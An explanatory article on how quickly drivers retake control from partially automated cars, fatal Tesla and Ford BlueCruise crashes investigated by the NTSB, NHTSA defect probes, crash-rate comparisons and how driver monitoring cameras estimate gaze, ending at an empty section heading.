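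Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that drivers take a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to take over when they are not under time pressure, depending on what else they are doing. Eriksson and Stanton therefore object to using experiments on emergency takeovers to decide how much notice a car should give before a routine handover. Seven seconds' notice may be enough to avoid a crash, but it could also make a driver brake or swerve unnecessarily on a quiet motorway.

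### Rebuilding awareness of the traffic

Lu and colleagues studied understanding separately from physical response by having 34 participants watch animated clips of motorway traffic without driving. The clips lasted between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked each car's speed relative to their own. Errors in the number and position of the cars stopped shrinking once the clips were 7 to 12 seconds long, but errors in relative speed were still shrinking at 20 seconds.

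The twenty-second result is less alarming than it sounds because the speed task was unusually hard. Every car in the clips was travelling within 9 km/h of the viewer's own speed. A driver approaches a stationary car on a motorway at over 100 km/h, a difference that is much easier to recognise at short range, and can avoid the car without knowing the speed of every other vehicle. However, the participants were watching the screen from the first frame, whereas a real driver might still be putting down a phone.

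Another experiment tested whether drivers could spot places where a hazard might appear, such as where a pedestrian might step out. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel and colleagues (2016) handed control back to drivers in a simulator 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before they reached such a place. Lu and colleagues report that drivers needed at least eight seconds to spot it as accurately as people who had been driving throughout. That is several times longer than it takes to get both hands on the wheel.

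Vehicle control can take even longer to settle. In *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), experienced drivers used an automated car on a simulated motorway. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. After the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections for the first ten seconds, then a burst of them, and their steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle. When the switch-off followed a long look away, their gaze also kept wandering for up to 40 seconds.

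Merat and colleagues suggest that about 40 seconds might be a "comfortable transition time". Their analysis covers ordinary motorway driving with gentle curves, where a driver whose car is already in the middle of its lane has little reason to steer, so it doesn't show how quickly drivers can avoid an obstacle. Gold and colleagues' drivers, who had a crash in front of them, steered within a few seconds. Merat and colleagues' sample is also slightly unclear, because they report results for 37 of 46 participants but say that 12 had missing data.

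### What makes takeovers slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which together reported 520 average takeover times. Liang and colleagues report that these averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The extremes come from very different tasks. Participants took 0.87 seconds in one experiment, where they only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, and almost 20 seconds in another, where the car gave them a 60-second countdown.

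To find out what caused such differences, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment, looked for patterns across experiments, and fitted a statistical model that combined the two. All three methods showed that drivers were slower when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the request included sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

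Drivers also take over more slowly in heavy traffic, at least in some experiments. Liang and colleagues reproduce figures from Körber and colleagues in which younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds at any level of traffic. This pattern would be expected if much of the delay comes from understanding the scene, since a crowded road takes longer to understand.

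Most drivers take over fairly quickly, but a few take far longer, and an average can hide them. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was slower, so a distracting task probably delays the slowest drivers more than it delays the typical driver. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a 2020 lecture on the meta-analysis, Martens and Zhang caution that collisions come from the outliers and that the analysis did not cover takeover quality.

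### Can a camera predict how quickly a driver will respond?

If drivers differ this much, a car could in principle adjust the warning to the person. Liang and colleagues propose giving each driver the takeover time the car predicts for them, plus a buffer. They advise against giving everyone as long as possible, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), Gomaa, Engel and colleagues tested warnings of 4, 8 and 12 seconds in a simulator. They recommend adapting the timing to the situation, and favour longer warnings for non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings.

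The hard part is predicting how quickly a driver will react. Gonçalves, Pardo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *It Matters Who Is Behind the Wheel*, using 105 simulated takeovers by 33 drivers of a Level 2 car. A monitoring camera recorded the drivers' eyes, and a machine learning model predicted each reaction time from data on the five seconds before the takeover request and facts about the driver and the situation. The most useful predictor was whether the driver had advanced training, as police and ambulance drivers do, followed by a measure of blinking that indicates fatigue. Time spent looking at the road helped less, and glances at the mirrors did not help.

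The model's typical error was 0.34 seconds. Its reported accuracy implies that guessing the average for everyone would have given an error of about 0.45 seconds, so the camera and the driver's details together reduced the error by roughly a tenth of a second. The improvement may be smaller for drivers who weren't in the training data. Each driver contributed about three takeovers, and the paper does not describe keeping each driver's takeovers in the same set when splitting the data for testing. If a driver's takeovers were in both the training and test sets, the model could have used age and experience to identify that driver.

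Gonçalves and colleagues describe their work as preliminary. Seeing Machines, which makes driver monitoring cameras, helped fund it and employs two of the researchers. The result suggests that identical glances can precede quite different responses, but it covers only how soon drivers reacted, not how well.

### Super Cruise disengagements on real roads

In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer studied takeovers outside the laboratory by lending 14 people in the Boston area a Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month each. The system prompted drivers to take over 265 times in 5,514 miles of use, about once every 21 miles. The reasons included roadworks, system faults and drivers pressing the accelerator too hard. The researchers analysed the 187 cases in which they could see the driver's eyes and hands and the system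 had been on for at least ten seconds.

Drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time before a disengagement. Hands-free drivers took an average of 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on the wheel. The time it takes to reach for the wheel may not explain the whole difference, because drivers who expect trouble are more likely to be holding it already.

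The share of drivers' glances directed at the road fell from 83% in the five seconds before a disengagement to 68% in the five seconds after, while the share directed at the instrument panel rose from 8% to 27%. Drivers were presumably checking the panel to find out what the car had stopped doing, which it displayed. Their hands settled on the wheel within about 1.5 seconds, but the share of glances at the road took about six seconds to begin recovering.

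These handovers were fairly gentle. Super Cruise keeps steering until the driver does, and adaptive cruise control stayed on afterwards in 89% of cases. The system's camera had also been checking that the driver faced the road. The 2.4-second figure therefore shows how quickly an alerted and fairly attentive driver resumes steering. It is of little use for estimating how quickly someone would respond if they were reading a message when the car failed to detect a hazard.

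### When the car gives no warning

In a silent failure, the driver has to notice the problem before responding to it. No tone interrupts a phone conversation or a daydream, and drivers who are looking down cannot begin to respond until they happen to look up. Takeover times measured from a request leave out this delay. The average also excludes drivers who never notice the hazard, because they have no takeover time.

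*Transition to Manual*, by Eriksson and colleagues, summarises an earlier review that provides some indirect evidence. Drivers of manual cars took about a second to respond to sudden events, and drivers with adaptive cruise control or assisted steering took 1.1 to 1.5 seconds longer when the automation suddenly failed. Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers took over more slowly when they received no request, or only a visual one, than when they heard or felt one.

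Drivers can notice a sudden failure when, for example, the car starts to drift out of its lane. When the automation fails to respond to a stationary car, there is no comparable sign that something is wrong. Drivers therefore probably need at least about two seconds to respond to many silent failures. Watching the road does not always prevent a crash, either. In a Volvo test-track experiment, some drivers hit an obstacle they had been looking at.

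### What these times mean at 120 km/h

The table shows how far a car would travel at 120 km/h during some of the times above.

| What happens | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hands reach the wheel after an urgent request | 1.5 s | 50 m |
| Average driver starts braking after a five-second warning | 2.06 s | 69 m |
| Average hands-free Super Cruise driver resumes steering | 2.4 s | 80 m |
| Median Tesla driver takes over without time pressure | 3.08 s | 103 m |
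| Median simulator driver takes over without time pressure | 4.56 s | 152 m |
| Drivers can spot a hidden hazard as well as manual drivers do | 8 s | 267 m |
| Level 3 car may begin to stop if the driver has not responded | 10 s | 333 m |
| Slowest Tesla driver takes over without time pressure | 15.4 s | 514 m |
| Slowest simulator driver takes over without time pressure | 25.7 s | 857 m |
| Steering settles after a handover | 35–40 s | 1.2–1.3 km |

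The ten-second figure comes from UN Regulation No. 157. After a Level 3 car requests a takeover, it must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop, although it may begin sooner after a severe failure. The regulation generally limits braking to 4 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 120 km/h needs another 8.3 seconds and 139 metres to stop.

Ten seconds is more than enough for a typical driver, and the automatic stop covers those who need longer. The slowest Tesla driver in the table would take over a car that had already slowed to about 42 km/h. The slowest simulator driver would find the car stopped, possibly in a traffic lane. The rule protects a driver less if they take the wheel after two seconds without first looking around, because they can end the waiting period early.

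Gold and colleagues' five-second scenario demands more of the driver than the regulation requires at Level 3, where the car must stop for stationary vehicles by itself. A Level 2 driver may get no takeover request and is not guaranteed a minimum time to respond.

If a Level 2 driver looks down at her phone for five seconds at 120 km/h, just as a stopped car comes into view 300 metres ahead, 133 metres remain when she looks up. If she then takes 2.3 seconds to respond, in line with the review that Eriksson and colleagues cite, she has less than 60 metres to brake. A hard stop on a dry road takes about 70 metres, so she will hit the car at about 50 km/h unless she can steer around it or automatic emergency braking helps her. If she had been watching and taken the same 2.3 seconds to respond, she would have stopped with more than 150 metres to spare.

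### What simulators can and cannot show

Almost all the studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used simulators, which let researchers safely present dozens of drivers with the same crash at the same distance. This makes simulators good for showing whether one condition is worse than another, such as a visual task compared with none, but the exact takeover times are harder to apply to real roads.

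Participants know they are in an experiment and that something is likely to happen, which should make them take over faster. They also learn from each event. Gold and Bengler found that takeover time and quality improved the second time drivers met a similar situation, even when it looked different. But a simulated crash cannot injure anyone, so participants may feel less need to hurry.

Eriksson and colleagues compared takeover times on the road and in a simulator. Twelve drivers took over from Tesla's Autopilot on English motorways after the same kind of non-urgent request that the 26 simulator drivers had received. The median was 3.08 seconds on the road and 4.56 seconds in the simulator. The danger of being on a real road may explain part of the gap, but the simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen, whereas the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla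 drivers had also received extra training, and a safety driver sat beside them.

The researchers nevertheless consider simulators valid for comparisons, partly because takeover times in the two settings had a correlation of 0.97. This is weak support, because they sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and any two sorted lists with a similar long tail will correlate strongly. The correlation shows only that both settings had many quick responses and a few slow ones.

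Liang and colleagues compare the average of 2.72 seconds in simulator studies with an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars. However, manufacturers' test drivers are paid to watch for failures. Google's professional drivers, for example, responded in 0.84 seconds on average, according to Eriksson and colleagues. The gap may therefore be due more to differences between the drivers than to differences between simulators and real cars.

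An hour-long simulator session also cannot reproduce the trust that builds up over months of uneventful driving. Gold and colleagues approximated that trust by telling participants that the system was flawless, but drivers who have come to believe this through their own commutes may be slower to accept that the car won't brake.

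## Do lapses of awareness cause crashes in partially automated cars?

Looking away from the road makes a crash more likely in an ordinary car, and investigators have blamed inattention for several deaths in partially automated cars. Nobody has yet measured how many crashes inattention causes when the automation is on, because no public record shows how far people drive with the automation on and where they look while using it.

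### The risk of looking away in ordinary driving

The best-known evidence comes from the 100-Car Study, an American project in the early 2000s that used cameras and sensors to record everyday driving in 100 cars for about a year. In *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, Klauer, Dingus and colleagues compared the seconds before crashes and near-crashes with uneventful driving. They found that glances away from the road totalling more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Brief glances to scan the surroundings reduced it.

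That comparison sampled uneventful driving at random from all the drivers, so differences between drivers could look like an effect of glances. A young driver on a Saturday night may look away more than average and also crash more for other reasons. In *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data*, Klauer, Guo and colleagues (2010) therefore compared each crash or near-crash with uneventful moments when the same person was driving at a similar time of day, on the same day of the week and in a similar position relative to junctions.

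They then divided the odds that the driver had looked away for at least two of the six seconds before an event by the same odds for the uneventful moments. This odds ratio was 1.6 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.0), compared with 2.1 using the earlier method. Differences in who was driving and when therefore probably accounted for some of the apparent danger of looking away, but most of it remained.

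The risk from short glances also accumulates. Looking away from the road for a total of three seconds in a 15-second period was enough to raise the odds of a crash or near-crash by 1.3 times. Industry guidelines at the time limited single glances to about two seconds, but a driver could stay within that limit and still look away for most of a minute.

The drivers were doing a second task for 23.5% of their driving time, and the effect on risk depended on the type of task. Simple tasks made no significant difference. Long tasks as a group, which included talking to passengers, were associated with a lower risk than driving without a second task. Complex tasks that needed several glances or button presses roughly doubled the risk.

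Most of the events in these analyses were near-crashes, and few of the crashes were serious. The 2010 comparison also did not match moments for traffic density, which could affect both how much drivers look away and how often they crash. A later American project, SHRP 2, recorded more than 3,000 drivers and many more crashes. Its rear-end crashes showed that the timing of a glance matters as well as its length. Even a short glance can lead to a crash if the gap to the vehicle ahead starts to close quickly just as the driver looks away.

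All these drivers did most of the steering themselves. A car with lane centring and adaptive cruise control stays in its lane and slows for most traffic during a two-second glance, which should make the typical glance safer. But a glance is just as dangerous when the automation misses something, and drivers using it look away more often and for longer. The odds ratio of 1.6 could therefore be too high or too low for partial automation.

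### Phone use that police reports miss

Police reports are the usual source for counting distracted crashes, but they miss most phone use. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) used data from safe-driving apps, which detect crashes and log what the driver does with the phone. It linked nearly 17,000 crashes detected by the apps in four US states between 2021 and 2024 to police reports of crashes within a mile and 15 minutes of them.

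Phone apps recorded drivers using their phones in the 30 seconds before impact in 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, while the police recorded phone use in less than 1%. The app figures include any unlocked screen, even one that was only displaying a map. But the gap is still wide when counting only drivers who were tapping, swiping or otherwise handling the phone. In the 15,301 two-vehicle crashes, the apps logged 590 such cases and the police recorded 17.

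The researchers could not tell who was at fault or whether the phone had anything to do with the crash. They also had no figure from uneventful driving to compare with the 8%. If the same drivers had their screens unlocked for 8% of all their time on the road, the figure would be no evidence of danger. People who volunteer for a safe-driving app may also use their phones less than other drivers do. The study does show that police reports are nearly useless for finding distraction, which limits any crash study that depends on them, including those on partial automation.

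### Four Tesla crashes

The NTSB has looked for inattention in individual Autopilot crashes since 2016, when a Model S drove under a lorry trailer crossing a highway in Williston, Florida, killing the driver. The car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. In January 2018, a driver in Culver City, California, survived when a Model S on Autopilot ran into a parked fire engine. The car had not detected the driver's hands for almost four minutes, and a witness had seen him looking down at what seemed to be a phone. Two months later, a driver died in Mountain View, California, when a Model X steered into a damaged crash barrier while a game was active on the driver's phone. In 2019, another driver died in Delray Beach, Florida, when a Model 3 hit a lorry crossing its path after detecting no hands on the wheel for about eight seconds.

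The NTSB sees a common pattern of overreliance in these cases, but the evidence of inattention varies. A phone game is fairly direct evidence. Investigators can infer little about where a driver was looking from the fact that their hands were off the wheel, and none of the four cars used a camera to track the driver's gaze. At Williston and Delray Beach, the strongest sign of inattention was that each driver failed to respond to a lorry in plain view.

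### San Antonio, February 2024

The two Ford Mustang Mach-E crashes left better evidence because each car had a camera pointed at the driver. At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode, following directions to a charging station. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle of the three lanes. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away, and the car hit the back of the Honda at 74.7 mph, where the limit was 70 mph. The Honda's driver died.

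The Ford had alerted its driver twice to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Each alert meant he had been looking elsewhere for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked back and forth between the centre screen and the windscreen, and watched the road for at most about a second in total. The monitoring system nevertheless classed him as attentive throughout those five seconds and gave no further alert.

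The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead of the Ford saw the Honda in time and changed lanes, by her own estimates between 5 and 15 seconds before the crash. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Neither driver remembered any lights on the Honda. However, a laboratory found that the filament in one of its rear bulbs had stretched, which happens when a filament is hot at the moment of impact, so at least one light was probably on.

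The NTSB could not find out why the Honda had stopped. Its driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times Texas's legal limit for driving, and he may have stopped there because he was drunk.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the Ford driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation system, which it attributed to overreliance on BlueCruise. It found that the Honda's position in the lane and the automation's inability to detect and respond to the Honda also contributed.

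The camera data leave little doubt that the driver was distracted. Whether he was distracted because he relied too much on the automation is less certain, since that depends on what he believed. The NTSB inferred that he did from his pattern of glances, the earlier alerts and signs that he understood how BlueCruise worked. He declined to be interviewed, and investigators never obtained the records for his second phone. People also look at navigation screens for too long in cars they steer themselves, so the distraction alone does not establish overreliance.

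### Philadelphia, March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 am, a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. BlueCruise was again in hands-free mode, and the car was going 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone. According to the NTSB, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Funk (2026), in *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*, reports instead that the two cars had collided. The Prius driver was standing in the road and the Elantra driver was getting out when the Ford hit the Elantra. Both men died. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

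Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the Ford had alerted its driver to look at the road. For the last five seconds, the monitoring system recorded her as looking through the windscreen and classed her as attentive with high confidence. But the camera also saved one picture, from two seconds before impact, which shows her sitting upright with her eyes open, holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that the object was probably a phone and that the system could not distinguish between a driver looking at a phone there and one looking at the road beyond it. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but they do not cover other apps.

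The phone is only one of several explanations. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol level at the time of the crash was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, based on a hospital test taken about three and a half hours later. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. Her blood also contained THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, but the amount does not show when she had used cannabis. A Hyundai Genesis just ahead of her had swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them from her until late.

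The Ford's combined radar and camera system detected a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact. The detection had a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking required a 5. The car requested a collision warning for the driver in the last 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, together with distraction, likely by a phone. It said the distraction stemmed from her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Her speed also contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed limit function properly with BlueCruise, which allowed her to drive that fast. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Funk reported in April 2026 that the case was still pending.

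The effects of the phone and the alcohol can't be separated in this case, because a drunk driver with no phone can also look straight at a stopped car and respond too late. No one knows whether she would have driven home in that state without BlueCruise, but members of the NTSB's board worry that some people use such systems to drive drunk.

### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

The NTSB concluded that both drivers had an adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and begin to avoid it. The table gives a rough check of this conclusion, using the NTSB's figures for how far ahead the drivers could see. It assumes that a driver takes 2.3 seconds to respond, as in the earlier example of a silent failure, and then brakes as hard as a dry road allows.

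| Situation | Clear view ahead | Distance needed to respond and stop | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, at 74.7 mph | 396 m | 147 m | 7.5 s |
| Philadelphia, at 71 mph | 160 m | 136 m | 0.7 s |
| Philadelphia, at the 45 mph limit | 160 m | 72 m | 4.4 s |

In San Antonio, an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to stop. He would have needed some of the 7.5 seconds to realise that the Honda was not moving, which is difficult from 300 metres away in the dark. But the Honda was still about 267 metres ahead when the second alert sounded. If the driver had looked up then and kept watching, he could have taken more than three seconds to recognise the problem and still have stopped.

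The Philadelphia driver had much less time. At her speed, even a sober driver who was watching the road would have had less than a second to spare, and possibly none if the Genesis was in the way. She might have steered around the Elantra, as the Genesis driver did, but that driver lost control and hit the barriers. Speed probably mattered at least as much as attention in this crash. This is consistent with the NTSB's analysis, which found that an attentive driver *at the posted limit* would likely have had enough time.

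Better automatic braking could also have changed the outcome in San Antonio, even if the driver had behaved the same way. To meet the 2029 US emergency braking standard, a car travelling at 62 mph will have to start braking about 45 metres before a stationary vehicle. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that began braking at that distance would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. It cites research in which the risk of serious or fatal injury is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. The crash had several causes, and removing any one of them might have saved the Honda's driver.

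### Ford's reply

Ford said that the NTSB "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was "a key factor in these incidents", according to CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*. The first statement is compatible with the NTSB's findings, because BlueCruise did much of what Ford had designed it to do. The cruise control did not respond to a stationary vehicle at high speed, and the monitoring system accepted very brief looks at the road. In both cases, the NTSB concluded that the design contributed to a death even though nothing had broken.

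The statement about alcohol fits the Philadelphia crash much better than the San Antonio one. In San Antonio, the drunk driver was in the stationary Honda. Police checked the Ford's driver at the scene and saw no signs of intoxication, though nobody tested his blood.

### Defect investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, determines whether a car has a safety defect. It opened an investigation into BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025, when the investigation covered an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) lists two more collisions in which a Mach-E with BlueCruise hit something stopped or slow in its lane, and two involving other Ford models with a hands-on system. It gives the range in which the cruise control ignores stationary objects as 62 mph and above, while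 the NTSB gives 65 mph and above. In June 2025, NHTSA was still asking Ford for data (*Information Request ID EA25001-01*).

The same investigation found 2,004 reports of problems that did not end in a crash, from BlueCruise cars and similar Fords. In many of them, the cruise control had not slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle, and the driver had to brake hard or the emergency braking activated. In the cases where the driver braked, the automation had failed in much the same way as in the fatal crashes, but the driver noticed in time. These cases are evidence that attention can prevent such crashes, but they do not show how often it does, because most people who brake for a stopped car never report it.

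NHTSA's largest review, of Tesla's Autopilot, lasted nearly three years and covered 956 crashes, according to Quartz. NHTSA sorted 467 of them into three types. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or other obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In the other 256, the car left the road, either because the driver had switched off the automated steering without realising or because the surface was slippery. In 59 of the crashes that NHTSA examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds.

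The 211 crashes are the largest set that anyone has linked to inattention under partial automation. But NHTSA mostly inferred the inattention from what the drivers failed to do, because few of the cars could record where the driver was looking. The review also had no comparison group. Drivers of ordinary cars also run into visible obstacles, and a review of 956 crashes in ordinary cars would find many that an attentive driver could have avoided.

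In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars, nearly all of those it had on American roads, because Autopilot's driver monitoring was weak. No part had broken, and Tesla changed Autopilot's alerts and controls with a software update. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April. It immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new software had crashed and its own preliminary tests had raised concerns.

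Two further investigations concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which handles more kinds of road but still needs a driver to supervise it. One began in October 2025, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations, and covers 2.9 million cars. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that NHTSA upgraded the other in March 2026 and extended it to about 3.2 million cars. According to Newsday, this second investigation concerns nine crashes in fog and other poor conditions, in which the software did not promptly alert the driver that its cameras were missing hazards. Inattention may explain fewer of these silent failures, because an attentive driver also sees less in fog.

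The newest investigation, from 21 September 2026, is into openpilot, software that runs on a device owners fit to their own cars. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that it covers about 30,000 devices made by the American company comma.ai. NHTSA knows of five crashes in which cars with a device hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and another 11 were injured. In one fatal crash, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit a stopped emergency vehicle. Comma.ai reported that the device appeared to be running third-party software.

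This is a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of an NHTSA investigation. So far NHTSA has confirmed that openpilot was on in "multiple crashes" and suspects that it did not adequately detect or respond to the vehicles ahead. The agency also quotes comma.ai's promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have", while the company's small print requires drivers to stay alert. The crashes resemble those in San Antonio and Philadelphia, but it is too early to say what the drivers were doing.

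### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

Crash investigations examine only crashes that happened, so they cannot show how many the automation prevents. A car that steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead might prevent enough crashes to outweigh any that inattention causes. Comparing the crash rates of cars with and without the system accounts for both effects.

The IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), published two such comparisons in 2024, using Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer insurance claims for rear-end crashes than Rogues without them, and the reduction was similar for BMWs. Adding partial automation brought no further benefit, according to Cars.com's *IIHS Study Says Partial Automation May Not Prevent Crashes*.

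Insurance claims do not record the type of road, so Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS repeated the comparison with police reports from 17 states. She looked only at rear-end and lane-departure crashes, which partial automation should prevent. Cars with partial automation seemed to crash less, but the difference was about the same on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system, as on fast ones. The difference was also largest in the dark, and some of the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights. Cicchino found no clear evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

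These results also contain no clear evidence that partial automation causes crashes, but such a study could detect an increase only if it were large, because neither the insurers nor the police recorded whether the system was on. If owners used it for a tenth of their driving, and it made a crash 50% more likely while it was on, their total crashes would rise by only 5%. That is smaller than the effect of emergency braking and could easily be hidden by differences in headlights and drivers. The increase would be smaller still if they used the system mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile.

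The studies could also find no difference because two real effects cancel out. Lane centring may stop some drowsy drivers from drifting off the road, while overreliance may lead others to hit stopped cars. The cars in these studies are now old, and HLDI accepts that newer systems may be safer. But newer systems may also encourage drivers to pay less attention, since many allow hands-free driving and fail less often.

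### Why incident reports cannot give a crash rate

Since July 2021, the US regulator NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes they learn of, such as those in which someone died, an airbag inflated or a vehicle needed towing, if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Tesla had filed 2,439 reports by December 2025, about 85% of the total. The next highest count was 99, and nine carmakers had filed fewer than ten each, according to the NTSB.

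Most of this gap comes from how carmakers find out about crashes. Tesla's cars send data to the company automatically, and this was the source for 83% of its reports. Ford's cars also send data, but the data don't show whether an airbag has inflated. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company. Funk reports that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said it was unfair to conclude from the number of reports that Tesla's system is worse.

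Raw report counts are misleading, as a comparison with Ford shows. Ford told NHTSA that about 2.5 million of its vehicles have some form of partial automation, and Tesla's 2023 recall covered a little over two million, so the two fleets are similar in size. Ford has filed 35 reports and Tesla about 70 times as many, but Teslas are unlikely to crash 70 times as often with the automation on.

Automatic reporting may not fully explain Tesla's higher count. Without the 83% of Tesla's reports that came from its cars' own data, about 415 remain, still 12 times Ford's total. Tesla's drivers may use Autopilot for many more miles, journalists and lawyers may pay more attention to Tesla crashes, or Teslas may really crash more often. We can't separate these explanations using the reports because carmakers do not have to state how many miles people drive with the system on. In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA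 to require this.

Even Tesla's reports have repeatedly been late. NHTSA began investigating the delays in August 2025, and Tesla attributed them to "an issue with data collection", according to IMPO's *Tesla Under Investigation After Delays in Reporting Self-Driving Crashes*. No US rule requires cars to record whether the automation was on or what alerts it gave. In the San Antonio crash, the Ford's main BlueCruise module saved nothing about the crash. The NTSB needed Ford's help and a special tool from a supplier to read what the driver monitoring system had saved.

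### How many crashes does inattention add?

Investigators can often establish that an attentive driver would have avoided a particular crash, as they did fairly convincingly in San Antonio. Establishing that the driver would have been attentive without the automation is much harder. The man in San Antonio needed a charging station and would have looked at the screen in any car, though perhaps not for five seconds at a time if he had been steering.

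Epidemiologists have a standard formula for estimating the share of crashes in a population of drivers that is due to a risk factor. If *p* is the share of crashes in which the factor was present, and *OR* is its odds ratio, the share due to it is approximately *p* × (*OR* − 1) / *OR*. For example, if drivers had looked away for two seconds or more before 40% of crashes, then with the 100-Car odds ratio of 1.6, looking away would account for 0.4 × 0.6 / 1.6, or 15% of the crashes.

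Neither number is available for partial automation. Few crash records show where the driver was looking, so *p* is unknown, and the only good odds ratios come from people who were steering for themselves. Even if both numbers were known, the result would include crashes that the same drivers would have had through inattention in an ordinary car. A researcher would have to subtract those to find how many crashes the automation adds, then compare the remainder with the number it prevents. But there is no record of the crashes it prevents, such as when a car stays in its lane while the driver dozes.

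The cameras now in many cars could supply much of the missing evidence. Researchers could repeat the 100-Car comparison for crashes with the automation on, comparing each driver's gaze before the crash with the same driver's gaze on similar roads when nothing happened. Ford already collects both kinds of data. Its monitoring system saves the last five seconds before a crash, and one of its data programmes transmits changes in gaze during ordinary driving from a random selection of cars. But Ford collects these data for its own use, five seconds is too short to capture a pattern like the one in San Antonio, and fatal crashes are so rare that a useful study would need records from several carmakers.

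## How does a camera work out where a driver is looking?

A driver monitoring camera takes pictures of the driver's face, and software estimates from each picture which way the driver is looking. The Ford Mach-E's software then labels that direction with the name of an area, such as the windscreen or the centre screen. Ford's record of the San Antonio driver's last five seconds is a series of these labels. Each label depends on several estimates made in sequence, so an early error can make the label wrong.

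### From an infrared picture to a head pose

Most systems light the driver's face with infrared lamps. Infrared wavelengths are slightly too long for people to see, so the lamps can shine all night without dazzling the driver. As Deans, Guy and colleagues explain in *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (2025), infrared lets the camera work independently of visible light. A filter over the lens can block most visible light, so street lamps and headlights disturb the picture less. But sunlight also contains infrared, so a low sun through the side window can still wash out half of the face.

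The software first finds the face in the picture, then locates landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the edges of the eyelids. These landmarks shift predictably as the head turns. When a driver turns towards the passenger seat, for example, the tip of the nose moves towards one cheek and the eyes appear closer together. The software works out what position and rotation would make the landmarks on a three-dimensional model face line up with those in the picture. This gives the head pose, which is the head's position and three angles: how far the head has turned to the side, tipped up or down, and leaned towards a shoulder.

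The camera's location affects which parts of the face it can record. Ford's camera looks up from the top of the steering column, where a hand on the upper part of the wheel can block its view. Subaru mounts its camera above the centre screen (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025, *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*). The steering wheel is less of an obstacle there, but the camera records the face at an angle whenever the driver looks at the road.

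### Why head pose is not enough

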